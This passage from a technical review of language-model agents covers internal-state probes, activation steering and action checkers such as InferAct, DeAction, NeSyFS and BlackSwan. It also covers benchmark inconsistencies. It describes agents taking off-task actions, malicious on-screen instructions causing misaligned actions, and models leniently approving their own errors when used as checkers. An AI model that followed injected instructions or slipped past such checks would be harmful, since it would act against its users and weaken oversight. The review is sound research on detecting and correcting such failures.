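In the grid, the probe stayed accurate when the model chose badly, and was right in over 95% of those states for all three models. This matters more than the contrast between the two middle columns, which only restates that the probe was more accurate than the model. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, chose the best move in 41.4% of grid states and its probe found it in 97.9%, so there could be few states where the model was right and the probe was wrong.

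In WebShop, the models picked the better product in only 49% to 55% of comparisons, which is about chance. This is partly because Luo and colleagues kept only pages where the model clicked on different products when sampled repeatedly, so it was already undecided. Some of the products scored as better may also have been no better. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two averages of 40 rewards each has a standard error of about 0.09, so two equally good products will usually get different scores. Most of the differences must still be real, or the probe could not have predicted 80% to 84% of them.

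### Natural Value Transport

If the model has the right evaluation but makes too little use of it, strengthening it should improve the choice. The obvious method is to push the activations in the direction the probe reads, but Luo and colleagues found that this had weak and inconsistent effects. They then looked at how activations change when the values themselves change, and used that to design a different push. They call the method Natural Value Transport. In the grid, it works as follows:

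1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one cell is free or blocked.
2. For each pair, they record the change in the probe's four estimates, Δv, and the change in the activations, Δh.
3. They fit a matrix B that makes BΔv as close as possible to Δh over all the pairs.
4. During a run, the probe picks the move it rates best. The program works out a change in value that would favour this move, multiplies it by B, and adds the result to the model's activations.

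For WebShop, each pair consists of two products on the same page. Natural Value Transport shifted the models' preferences most consistently in the later layers. Random or scrambled pushes of the same size did not reliably shift them, so the direction matters.

| Model | Grid success | WebShop reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
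| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The grid results come from 100 maps, so GPT-OSS-20B's gain is six maps. In WebShop, the 32B model's starting score of 0.358 is higher than its average of 0.293 over all 1,502 tasks because the test covered only the 454 runs with at least one choice between several products. If the other tasks were unaffected, the overall average would rise to about 0.32. The model looped in 29.4% of all its WebShop runs but in only 2.0% of the selected ones, so the WebShop test is a poor guide to whether the method prevents loops. In the grid, the method reduced the share of runs with a loop from 85% to 64% for the 7B model, from 43% to 38% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 41% to 32% for the 32B model.

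These gains show that the probe's ranking was good enough to guide the agent, but not that the model began to use its own evaluation, since the program chose which action to push the model towards. The push may also have changed the model's representation of the map. The matrix B comes from prompts in which a free cell became blocked, so adding its output may work much like telling the model that the way ahead is blocked. Luo and colleagues accept that more than value may change between such prompts.

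### What the model has and what the probe adds

A probe has an advantage over the model because it learns from correct answers. Luo and colleagues fitted their probe on 1,200 maps labelled with the right values, while the model had only its instructions. The prompt states where the goal is and which neighbouring cells are blocked. If the activations record this information, a fitted probe could rank many moves correctly by adding points for moves towards the goal and subtracting points for blocked cells, even if the model never worked out the value of a move.

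One way to test this is to train an equally simple program directly on the facts in the prompt. If it does as well as the probe, the activations may hold nothing more than those facts. Luo and colleagues compared their probes only with untrained rules, such as counting rows and columns. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran this control in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, using games where an opponent's strategy or cards are hidden. When it took several steps to infer the hidden fact, such as which of two types the opponent was, the simple program stayed near chance and the probe did much better. The model had therefore done some of the inference itself.

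Sobotka and colleagues also found that, in a repeated game with two actions, choosing the best reply to the model's decoded belief about the opponent would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This held for Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. But the belief was about how often the opponent chose each action, and the simple program nearly matched the probe because counting past moves is almost enough to estimate this. The result shows that the models used the available evidence poorly, but it is weaker evidence that they ignored a conclusion they had already reached. The prompt also told them to answer with only a single letter, which left little room for written calculation.

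The value labels that define the better action in the grid also assume that unknown cells are free, although the prompt warns that an unknown cell "does not mean free". Suppose a route through unseen cells takes four moves if it is clear, and a known route takes six. If the first route is blocked, the agent finds out after one move and has to go back and take the known route, for a total of eight moves. If the probability of a blockage is p, the unseen route takes 4 + 4p moves on average, so the known route is better when p is more than one half. The labels would still count the known route as the wrong choice. A real belief would assign a probability to each possibility, as in the tiger problem. The problem with the labels cannot justify the loops, however, because an agent learns nothing new by going back and forth over cells it has already seen.

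### Mistaken maps in a visible grid

A second study suggests a different cause. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B text grids of 7 to 15 cells a side, with every wall visible. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A linear probe got only 39% of cells right on one grid size, so they used a small neural network, which got about 70%. It placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but often missed walls.

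Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This share ranged from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on the density of walls. They conclude that many failures happen because the model acts sensibly on an inaccurate internal picture of the grid.

Their other results weaken this conclusion. If the model acted on the reconstructed map, its moves should fit that map better than the true grid, but 87% were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the reconstruction. Of the moves that were wrong on the reconstruction, between 61% and 87% were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. The model must have used information that the probe missed. Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal hides the model's uncertainty. Allowing several candidate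 positions did account for more of its moves, but a test that accepts more positions will accept more moves regardless of what the model represents.

When Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid with no door, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model has learned from games that keys lead to progress, which would make moving towards a key locally plausible even when the whole grid is visible and the key has no use.

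The two studies' data do not conflict. Both include GPT-OSS-20B, but reading walls from a large drawing is a different task from using a short list of coordinates, and a model could fail at each for different reasons. The studies' interpretations do compete, because each treats a probe's output as what the model represents. The same bad move can look like the result of a mistaken belief if the probe is inaccurate, or like a failure to use a correct belief if the probe is very accurate.

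*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with the earlier grid study and tests the same model on a visible grid with a key and a door. The researchers inferred the model's preferences from its choices, then measured how much value each action lost compared with the best action under the decoded belief. This loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the decoded position became less precise, so a more precise representation of the grid does not seem to explain the improvement. The measure is rough because the inferred preferences predicted only 45.2% of the model's post-reasoning moves in new states, compared with 25% for guessing.

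In a related test, Okcu and colleagues trained the same kind of value model on the same activations with two sets of labels, one for optimal moves and one for the agent's own moves. It predicted the optimal moves 96.0% of the time and the agent's moves 45.4% of the time. They take this to mean that the activations rank the actions better than the agent's behaviour does. The gap could also arise because optimal moves follow a regular pattern, which is easier to learn than erratic choices.

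Okcu and colleagues changed the model's choice far more often with words than with edits to its activations. When they added a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct, it switched to that move in at least 90% of cases, or 62.5% if it was already more than 95% sure of its choice. Pushing the activations towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. These edits may have failed because the information is spread over many layers, so the model could still be using it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in one layer, the model's move changed in none of 456 trials, but replacing them in every layer always changed it.

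### Asking the model for the facts

A researcher can question the model instead of using probes. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested the reasoning model GPT-6.1 and 17 fast systems that choose from a list of actions without writing out their reasoning. For the same moment in a run, they asked separately for the next action and for facts such as what the agent was carrying. Among the six most accurate systems, the share of wrong actions that occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly ranged from 73% to 85%, with the highest share for GPT-6.1.

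These shares are high partly because the systems usually got the facts right. GPT-6.1 had every fact right in 94% of situations, so most of its errors would occur in those situations even if misreading made no difference. Misreading still matters, though, because GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in 30% of the situations where it got a fact wrong, compared with about 10% of those where it had every fact right.

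Also, when a system reports the facts correctly but acts wrongly, this shows a fault in its decision only if those facts are enough to determine the right action. Li and colleagues therefore generated situations in which the facts were enough. Some systems read every fact correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to choose from the full transcript. A short program that combined the systems' own answers about the facts chose correctly at least 96% of the time. This is better evidence of unused information than a probe provides, because the systems supplied the facts themselves.

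In ALFWorld, the systems often lacked the next subgoal. Supplying it raised the accuracy of JEV, one of the fast systems, by 16 points, while no set of facts raised it by more than five. ReflAct likewise gained little from stating the situation and much more from relating it to the goal.

### The knowing-doing gap

Models can also write down the right choice and then make another. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this knowing-doing gap with Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024. On each of 50 turns, the agent presses one of several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and tries to earn as much as possible in total. The researchers prompted the model to use upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard method that picks the button with the highest score. As in FLARE's search, the score is an average, here the button's average reward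 so far, plus a bonus for rarely tried options.

The model correctly identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it made the greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, but on either figure the model usually did not press the button it had identified as highest-scoring.

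Departing from UCB was a clear failure to follow a calculation, but it was not always a misaligned step. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than UCB did, because exploring so many options takes a while to increase the reward.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. Both versions lost less reward afterwards, and the 2B version tried 12% more of the buttons. In noughts and crosses, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. It still left some buttons untried, but giving it an extra point during training for each new button it tried raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues say training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their main results after training concern exploration and reward, and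 the 87% and 21% figures come from the larger model, which did not receive this training.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options and a 7-billion-parameter agent trained to read research papers. When its reasoning was correct, the agent took the right action 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. A random choice would be right a third of the time. Both models reasoned correctly on fewer than one step in six, so at this size most of the errors began in the reasoning, before the choice of action.

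## Checking a proposed action against the task

A model that proposes a bad action can sometimes recognise the mistake when asked about the action separately. Developers can use this ability without changing how a reactive agent chooses actions, by adding a check that a proposed action must pass before it is carried out. The check has to tell useful actions from harmful or pointless ones, often with no more information than the agent had, but it doesn't have to find the best action.

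### Inferring the task from behaviour

The simplest check asks a model whether the agent's behaviour so far is correct. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, take a less direct route. Their method, InferAct, first works out what task the agent seems to be doing:

1. InferAct steps in when the agent is about to take an action that could be costly.
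2. A language model reads the agent's actions and observations, but not the user's instruction, and writes down the task that would explain them.
3. The model then compares the two tasks and judges whether completing the inferred one would also complete the user's.
4. If the answer is no, but the agent may still be partway through, the model judges whether it is on the right track.
5. If the agent still seems to be off track, InferAct alerts the user, who makes the final decision and can give feedback.

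The comparison in the third step works in only one direction. Buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs satisfies a request for a vanity bench, but buying just any vanity bench does not satisfy a request for a grey one with metal legs.

In one WebShop run, the user wanted blackout window shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. The agent selected custom-sized blackout shades and was ready to buy them. The purchase was locally plausible because the product was the right type, and the other checking methods in the example accepted it. InferAct detected that buying custom-sized shades did not match the user's task and raised an alarm before the purchase.

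Fang and colleagues picked the consequential actions by hand. In WebShop, the only one is clicking "Buy Now", so the agent can search and open pages without interruption. In ALFWorld, they chose cleaning, heating or cooling an object, and finishing the task.

The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo performed the tasks, and three models were each tested as the checker on three kinds of task. InferAct scored best in eight of the nine combinations of checker and task, on a measure that weights recognising bad runs and good runs equally. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo checking ALFWorld runs, where the published figures imply that InferAct caught 15 of the 18 failed runs but also raised 19 false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo raised issues the task did not mention, such as whether an apple needed slicing before it was heated.

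Even InferAct's best WebShop result, with Llama-3-70B as the checker, was modest. By the same reasoning, it flagged 202 of 272 purchases and was right about 149, or 74%. Flagging every purchase would have been right 67% of the time, because the agent usually chose the wrong product. The flags were still useful for choosing which tasks to review when attention was limited. When a simulated user could review fewer than half the tasks in each round, written feedback raised the agent's success rate from 30.0% to 47.7% over three rounds, compared with 57.0% when every task was reviewed.

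Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, retested InferAct with 2025 models on 2,264 human-labelled computer-use steps. Between 47% and 56% of its alarms were correct, depending on the model, which was only a little better than flagging every step, since 44% of the steps were misaligned. The test was harder than InferAct's original one because a few clicks in the middle of a task may not reveal what the task is.

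In tests by its developers, the DeAction checker was right in 73% to 90% of the alarms it raised. It approves obviously suitable actions after a quick check. For the others, it works out what the action does and predicts its consequences. In live runs, the quick check cleared 45% of actions in an average of 3.2 seconds, and all checking took about a quarter of the time per step. Part of DeAction's advantage may come from a stage that looks for malicious instructions on the screen, since such instructions caused more than half of the misaligned actions. On ordinary computer tasks, adding DeAction lowered one agent's success rate by 2.2 percentage points and raised two others' by 4.7 and 0.6.

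Ning and colleagues count an inefficient or exploratory step as aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the task. A checker built to this standard will approve many steps, such as searching an unlikely drawer first, even when a better step is available. It can stop an agent from leaving the task, but it does not compare action values.

### Quick actions with a slow fallback

InferAct refers doubtful actions to a person. NeSyFS, the agent designed by Xu and Fekri, sends actions that fail a check back to the model, and switches to a slower planner if the model's quick actions keep failing. SwiftSage, from 2023, had already paired a fast module that picks actions directly with a slower one that plans subgoals.

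Every part of NeSyFS uses the same memory, a knowledge graph of three-part statements such as (apple 1, at, sidetable 1) and (you, cleaned, tomato 1). After each observation, a language model extracts new statements and compares them with the stored ones about the same objects. When the agent walks to the fridge, for example, (you, at, fridge 1) replaces (you, at, cabinet 1). Before each choice, the model selects the objects that matter to the task, and the program retrieves the statements connected to them.

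The graph gives the agent a short, current description of its situation and can record past events, such as having cleaned a tomato. However, it stores statements as facts and has no standard way to express uncertainty, such as a 70% chance that the milk is in the fridge.

At each step, the model reads the retrieved statements and the latest observation, reasons briefly as in ReAct, and proposes an action. A separate prompt then asks the same model whether that action fits the task. The model answers five times, and the action goes ahead only if at least four answers are "yes". Otherwise, the model sees the reasoning behind the refusal and proposes another action. After three refusals, the planner takes over. ReflAct also makes the agent relate its situation to the goal, but does so before the agent proposes an action.

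### Four votes out of five

Suppose a single check wrongly passes a bad action 30% of the time and correctly passes a good one 80% of the time. If the five answers are independent, the chances of at least four "yes" answers are

Bad action: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.03

Good action: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74

| Rule | Bad actions let through | Good actions sent back |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 20% |
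| At least three of five | 16% | 6% |
| At least four of five | 3% | 26% |

A simple majority stops more bad actions than a single check and sends back fewer good ones. If one proposal in ten is bad, requiring a fourth vote stops about 13 more bad actions per 1,000 proposals but sends back about 184 more good ones. The fourth vote is worthwhile if a bad action does at least 14 times as much harm as a needless refusal. NeSyFS applies the same rule to every action, although buying the wrong product may do that much harm and opening the wrong drawer hardly could.

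The calculation also depends heavily on the five answers being independent. If the model always approves the same 30% of bad actions and always rejects the rest, all five answers will agree, and the vote will let through 30% of bad actions, just as a single check would. Repeating the question removes random errors, but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

### Planning over several imagined futures

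The NeSyFS planner is based on sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that keeps a set of samples, called particles, and repeatedly copies the promising ones while dropping others. Xu and Fekri follow a "twisted" version, which uses estimates of how each particle will turn out to guide the selection along the way. Here a particle is one imagined future, made up of actions, predicted observations and predicted knowledge graphs. The planner works as follows:

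1. It makes six copies of the present situation.
2. For each copy, the language model proposes an action, predicts what the agent would observe, and updates the graph to match.
3. The model judges whether that move made progress towards the goal. The particle's weight is exp(λδ), where δ is 1 for progress and 0 for none, and λ is set to 1.
4. The program draws six particles at random to form the next set, with chances proportional to their weights. It can draw the same particle more than once.
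5. It repeats the last three steps until each future is five steps long, counting the present one. It then picks a particle at random and carries out its first new action.

Suppose there are three futures, and the model judges that two of them made progress. Their weights are about 2.72, 2.72 and 1, so each draw picks them with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Over three draws, the third future is kept at least once about 40% of the time, and each of the others about 81%. A good future can therefore survive one mistaken judgement, whereas beam search would drop it as soon as enough others scored higher. A larger λ makes the selection stricter. With λ = 3, the third future's chance on each draw is about 0.02.

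The theory behind the method assumes that the weights reflect each future's actual chance of success. A yes-or-no judgement of progress is a rough substitute, and it may undervalue a step whose only purpose is to gather information. All six futures also start from the same graph and share any error in it. Their actions come from the same prompt as the quick actions, so the planner can choose only among actions the model already tends to propose. The agent then takes the selected action without another check.

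Xu and Fekri compared this particle planner with a tree search like RAFA's. With GPT-5 on ALFWorld, tree search succeeded on 96% of tasks and used 49 million tokens, while the particle planner succeeded on 92% and used 15 million. Across two models and two environments, tree search scored 3 to 5 points higher but used 2.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens. These results do not support the claim that the particle planner handles uncertainty better.

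### Results and accuracy of the check

Each cell below gives the success rate with ReAct, then with NeSyFS.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.2% / 93.6% | 38.7% / 63.3% | 35.5% / 69.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.2% / 91.1% | 32.7% / 51.3% | 28.3% / 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% / 89.6% | 37.1% / 62.5% | 33.1% / 67.1% |

NeSyFS also beat Reflexion, RAFA, SwiftSage and ABBEL in every comparison, although SwiftSage ran without the special training its fast module normally receives. Xu and Fekri report a nearly 100% improvement over ReAct and Reflexion, but that figure fits only the ScienceWorld success rates. With GPT-5 on ALFWorld, the relative gain over ReAct was 20%.

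The ReAct baseline for NeSyFS on ALFWorld seems low. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 85.1% with ReAct in the original ReflAct study. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.8% for ReAct with Qwen3.5-27B, which leaves almost no room for a check to help. Prompts and settings differ between these studies, but some of the gain from NeSyFS may reflect a weak baseline.

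To measure the check itself, Xu and Fekri had people label the actions in a set of runs as right or wrong. They then calculated the effective reliability of the actions that the check approved:

Effective reliability = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong)

A score of 1 means every approved action was right, and 0 means half were. With GPT-5 on ALFWorld, the check scored 0.71 when it used the graph, so about 86% of the actions it approved were right ((1 + 0.71) ÷ 2). About 78% were right when it used the full history instead, and about 80% when it used a written belief. On the other two benchmarks, about 83% of the actions approved using the graph were right.

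Fang and colleagues apply the same formula to alarms instead of approvals. InferAct's score of −0.118 with GPT-4 Turbo on ALFWorld means 44% of its alarms were right, but the score does not directly measure the actions InferAct let through.

With an 86% success rate, about one approved action in seven is still wrong. At the error rates in the voting example, 96% of approved actions would be right even if half of all proposals were bad. So either most of the proposals were bad, single checks are less accurate than in the example, or the five answers often share the same mistake. The 86% figure also does not show how many errors the check removed, because that depends on how many proposals were right before checking.

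Adding the check raised task success on all three benchmarks, with every form of memory tested. But a refusal gives the agent another attempt, which might help even if the refusal was arbitrary. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this possibility. Its checker, JevAct, examines an agent's attempts to change records or hand a customer over to a person. On airline customer-service tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50.0% of the time without JevAct and 72.0% with it. With a placebo program that sent back every proposed change once, whether or not anything was wrong, the success rate was still 50.0%.

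With the open model gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, sending back every proposed change raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32.0% to 42.0%, as much as the full checker did. The gain apparently came from the second attempt alone. Xu and Fekri's comparison of agents with and without a check cannot separate the effect of checking from the effect of a second attempt.

### When the same model acts and checks

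A model may judge its own actions too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked models to write software patches and then rate whether they were correct. When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it scored a patch that passed its tests above one that failed in 99% of comparisons. This fell to 89% when the model rated each patch in the same response in which it wrote it, mainly because it rated bad patches more highly. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models miss errors in their own output that they correct when the errors seem to come from elsewhere.

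NeSyFS avoids some of this bias by asking about the action in a separate prompt, from a third-person point of view, but this does not remove gaps in the model's knowledge. In tests with medical images in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models judged wrong answers in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. At these ratios, a model that accepts another's error half the time would accept a comparable error of its own about 70% to 90% of the time.

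Even with the first answer hidden, the models repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases when they answered the question again from scratch. Medical images are hard for small models, so the rate may be much lower for a strong model checking text. Still, shared errors like these would make NeSyFS's five votes much less useful than the calculation that assumes independent votes suggests.

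Using a different model as the checker should help if it makes different mistakes. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Agreement between two checkers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement alone cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a correct answer.

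Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. One review by the model that wrote the programs and documents and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the benefit may come from that model's ability rather than its independence. Song also could not verify all the records of the original model's reviews.

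### Looking for evidence against an action

Voting and second opinions add no new information about the environment. If the fact that makes an action wrong is still hidden, the checker has to look for it. Oh and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. It confirms the amount and finds the guest list, so the payment requests look right. But one guest had cancelled by message, and the agent never checked the messages.

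The BlackSwan method applies only to actions that change something. Before such an action, the model predicts what the action will achieve and lists specific ways that prediction could be wrong. It then checks each one against earlier observations or new lookups that change nothing. If the evidence confirms any of these doubts, the agent must propose a new action.

Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, in which an agent carries out requests using nine simulated apps. On the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% with ReAct and 84.7% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, an earlier checker that looks for evidence that an action's requirements are met, reached 63.5% in Oh and colleagues' reconstruction and 69.8% in its original paper.

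They then varied the question that the checker asked and whether it had to write out its points before investigating.

| Question | Points written first | Points formed while investigating |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults helped only when the model first committed to a list. Without one, it could investigate the doubts that were easiest to dismiss and overlook the rest. Writing the list first helped with either question.

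BlackSwan raised success on WebShop by 12.7 points over ReAct, from 38.1% to 50.8%. On ALFWorld, where ReAct already scored 98.8%, it gained 0.7 points, or about one task in 134.

The most common error in AppWorld was leaving out a required change. This error is the hardest for an action checker to catch because the agent never proposes the missing action. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. It may have done better partly because it also challenges the action that marks the task as finished. It rejected that action in 20.7% of the tasks that ended in failure and 2.9% of those that succeeded.

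A checker can also test for the wrong thing. JevAct's questions came from the company's policy, not from the customer's request, so they could miss an error that broke no company rule, such as booking a flight on the wrong day. In a sample of 101 incorrect calls, they would have missed 42 for this reason.

### Calls, tokens and simple programs

NeSyFS needs at least six model calls for a quick action that passes at once, one to propose it and five to check it, whereas ReAct uses one call per step. Three refusals bring the total to 19. The planner then adds at least 96 calls, since it simulates four moves for each of six particles and each move takes four calls, for an action, an observation, a graph update and a progress judgement. These counts exclude maintaining the agent's real memory. The five votes can run at the same time, so the delay grows less than the computation. In the comparison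 with tree search, where planning began after a single refusal, NeSyFS with GPT-5 averaged about 112,000 tokens per ALFWorld task.

With three of the four models tested on AppWorld's harder tasks, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as ReAct at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. With the fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash, it raised the success rate from 77.5% to 83.5%.

Some checks do not need a language model. A program can compare the dates and amounts in a booking with the stored records. It can also test whether a command's options exist before running it, as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes. In the JevAct experiment, checks written as ordinary code raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 50.0% to 68.0% on their own. Adding a separate 27-billion-parameter model to judge the conversation raised it to 72.0%, for less than a fifth of a cent per task.

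A program can only check what the action makes explicit. If an agent issues the command "Insert after line 12" but the file has changed since the agent last read it, the command is still valid and the text goes in the wrong place. If the agent must also quote the line it expects to find there, the program can detect the mismatch and reject the command.

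## What benchmarks and long runs show

Most of the evidence for these correctives consists of success rates, the share of tasks an agent finishes, but two agents with very different faults can have the same success rate. Suppose a task has 20 decisions, and a bad decision ruins the run unless the agent recovers from it. One agent decides correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. Another decides correctly 95% of the time and recovers from four in five mistakes. Both get past each decision with probability 0.99, so both finish about 82% of their tasks (0.99²⁰). If the first agent recovered as often as the second, it would finish about 96%. The second already recovers well and mainly needs to make fewer mistakes.

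### One method, many scores

ReAct on ALFWorld is the most common baseline in this literature, and its score varies widely from paper to paper.

| Source | Model | Success with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 85.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 53.0% |
| Xu and Fekri | Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% |
| Xu and Fekri | GPT-5 | 78.2% |
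| Xu and Fekri | GPT-5-mini | 71.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 61.3% |

The 61.3% from the FLARE paper is for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o, which scored 85.1%. It is the highest of three scores for GPT-4o-mini, and the lowest is 45.5%, from Jung and Jung's rerun. The 15.8-point gap is too large to be due to chance and is about as large as the gain from FLARE.

GPT-5's score is more surprising because GPT-5 is newer and stronger than GPT-4o, yet it scored 6.9 points lower. Chance could explain much of that gap. If both papers used the same 134 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below 0 to about 14 points, even counting Xu and Fekri's three runs as independent. But chance does not explain why GPT-5 failed to do better. It also scored slightly below Llama-3.3-70B in the same paper, so something in the set-up may have held it back.

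The prompt is one possible explanation. Xu and Fekri started from ReAct's original code, which was written for the models of 2022, while Kim and colleagues used a later instruction and a single worked example. A prompt that suits one model can badly hurt another's performance, as ordinary ReAct examples did with GPT-4 in Bhambri and colleagues' tests.

Success rates also depend on the step limit. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of 20 closed places, checking each place takes two steps, and the rest of the task takes eight. With a limit of 30 steps, the agent can check 11 places and succeeds 55% of the time. With a limit of 50, the same agent can check them all and always succeeds. The test of LAMB stopped at 30 actions, but many papers don't report their limit.

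Papers that name the same benchmark can also test on different tasks. Wang and colleagues describe their test in one place as the standard set of unseen games, and in another as 200 tasks sampled from the environment. The standard test set used by Kim and colleagues has only 134 tasks. Some types of chore are much harder than others, so a different mix changes the score.

The largest discrepancy is on ScienceWorld, and a difference in scoring rules probably explains it. With ReAct, GPT-4o succeeded on 55.9% of tasks in Kim and colleagues' study, while GPT-5 succeeded on 35.5% in Xu and Fekri's. Yet GPT-5 had the higher average reward, 72.2 out of 100 compared with 68.7 for GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues counted a task as a success if the agent earned at least 70% of the full reward. If Xu and Fekri required the full reward, GPT-5 could have made more progress on average and still succeeded on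 far fewer tasks.

Gains over ReAct, like raw scores, cannot rank these methods, because each started from a different model and prompt. On ALFWorld, FLARE added 16.5 points to ReAct with GPT-4o-mini, NeSyFS added 15.4 with GPT-5, and ReflAct added 8.2 with GPT-4o. But NeSyFS removed the largest share of ReAct's failures (71%), followed by ReflAct (55%) and FLARE (43%).

A comparison within one paper holds more conditions fixed than a comparison across papers. It can show that a change helped in that set-up, though the baselines may still differ from the methods they are named after. For example, ABBEL updates its written belief after every observation, while Xu and Fekri's version stores observations and updates the belief only when enough have accumulated. That version's 77.6% with GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence of how well the original ABBEL would perform.

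### Measures that locate the fault

Some studies also measure what happens during a run.

| Measure | What it records | What the researcher must know |
|---|---|---|
| First-error step | When the run first leaves a good path | Every good path |
| Recovery rate | How often a run succeeds after its first error | Every good path, and the outcome |
| Loop rate | How many runs repeat the same steps to no purpose | The transcript |
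| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities match the facts | The true state |

A late first error suggests that an agent starts well, and a high recovery rate suggests that it notices its mistakes. But Wang and colleagues define the first error differently for knowledge-graph questions and for ALFWorld, so the step at which it occurs is not directly comparable between the two. For knowledge-graph questions, it is the first step off every optimal path, and an agent can still recover by taking a longer route. For ALFWorld, it is the step after which no continuation can succeed, so recovery is impossible by definition.

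Both definitions also use facts that the agent may not have. An agent looking for milk might sensibly open a nearby cupboard before walking to the fridge. If the milk is in the fridge, opening the cupboard was not on the shortest path, so the first definition counts a good decision as an error. Judging the step on the information the agent had would avoid this, but few studies attempt it.

Published process figures do not always fit the success rates reported with them. On WebQSP, one of the three question sets, Wang and colleagues report that the greedy agent chose a trap first 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of its first errors. A trap is by construction a step off the best path, so even with no other mistakes the agent could answer at most 48.2% + 0.061 × 51.8%, or about 51%, of the questions. Yet the lowest accuracy they report for it on WebQSP is 73.8%. The two sets of figures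 may cover different questions, for instance if the trap rate was measured only on questions where the researchers had found a trap. In that case, the trap and recovery rates are useful for comparing methods on those questions, but they do not break down the overall failure rate.

Loops are easier to detect because a researcher can find them without knowing the best action, but repetition is not always a fault. In the tiger problem, an agent that listens three times in a row updates its belief after each growl. By contrast, the soap-bar agent that kept trying to go to cabinet 1 learned nothing after the first attempt. A loop rate should therefore count only repetitions that leave the agent's information unchanged. The rate also depends on the step limit, since a longer run gives an agent more time to get stuck.

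Calibration is the only measure in the table that assesses beliefs directly. Combined with the other measures, it can help show why an agent chose badly. If the agent's probabilities were accurate, better tracking of the state is unlikely to help much. If they were inaccurate, the researcher can ask whether the agent misread its evidence or collected too little, as the prose-belief version of GPT-4o did when it opened a door after one growl.

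### Long histories

Short benchmarks may miss faults that appear only after many steps. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave web agents pairs of subtasks in which the second depended on information from the first. They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two subtasks, which lengthened the history to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. The information the agent needed was still available, but the agent had to search more text to find it.

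Success fell from 40–50% without the added material to below 10% with long histories. The four models, which included Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1, failed mostly by getting stuck in loops or losing track of the original objective. Having the agent summarize the relevant information helped only modestly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to current models. The design is still valuable because it changes the length of the history while keeping the task the same.

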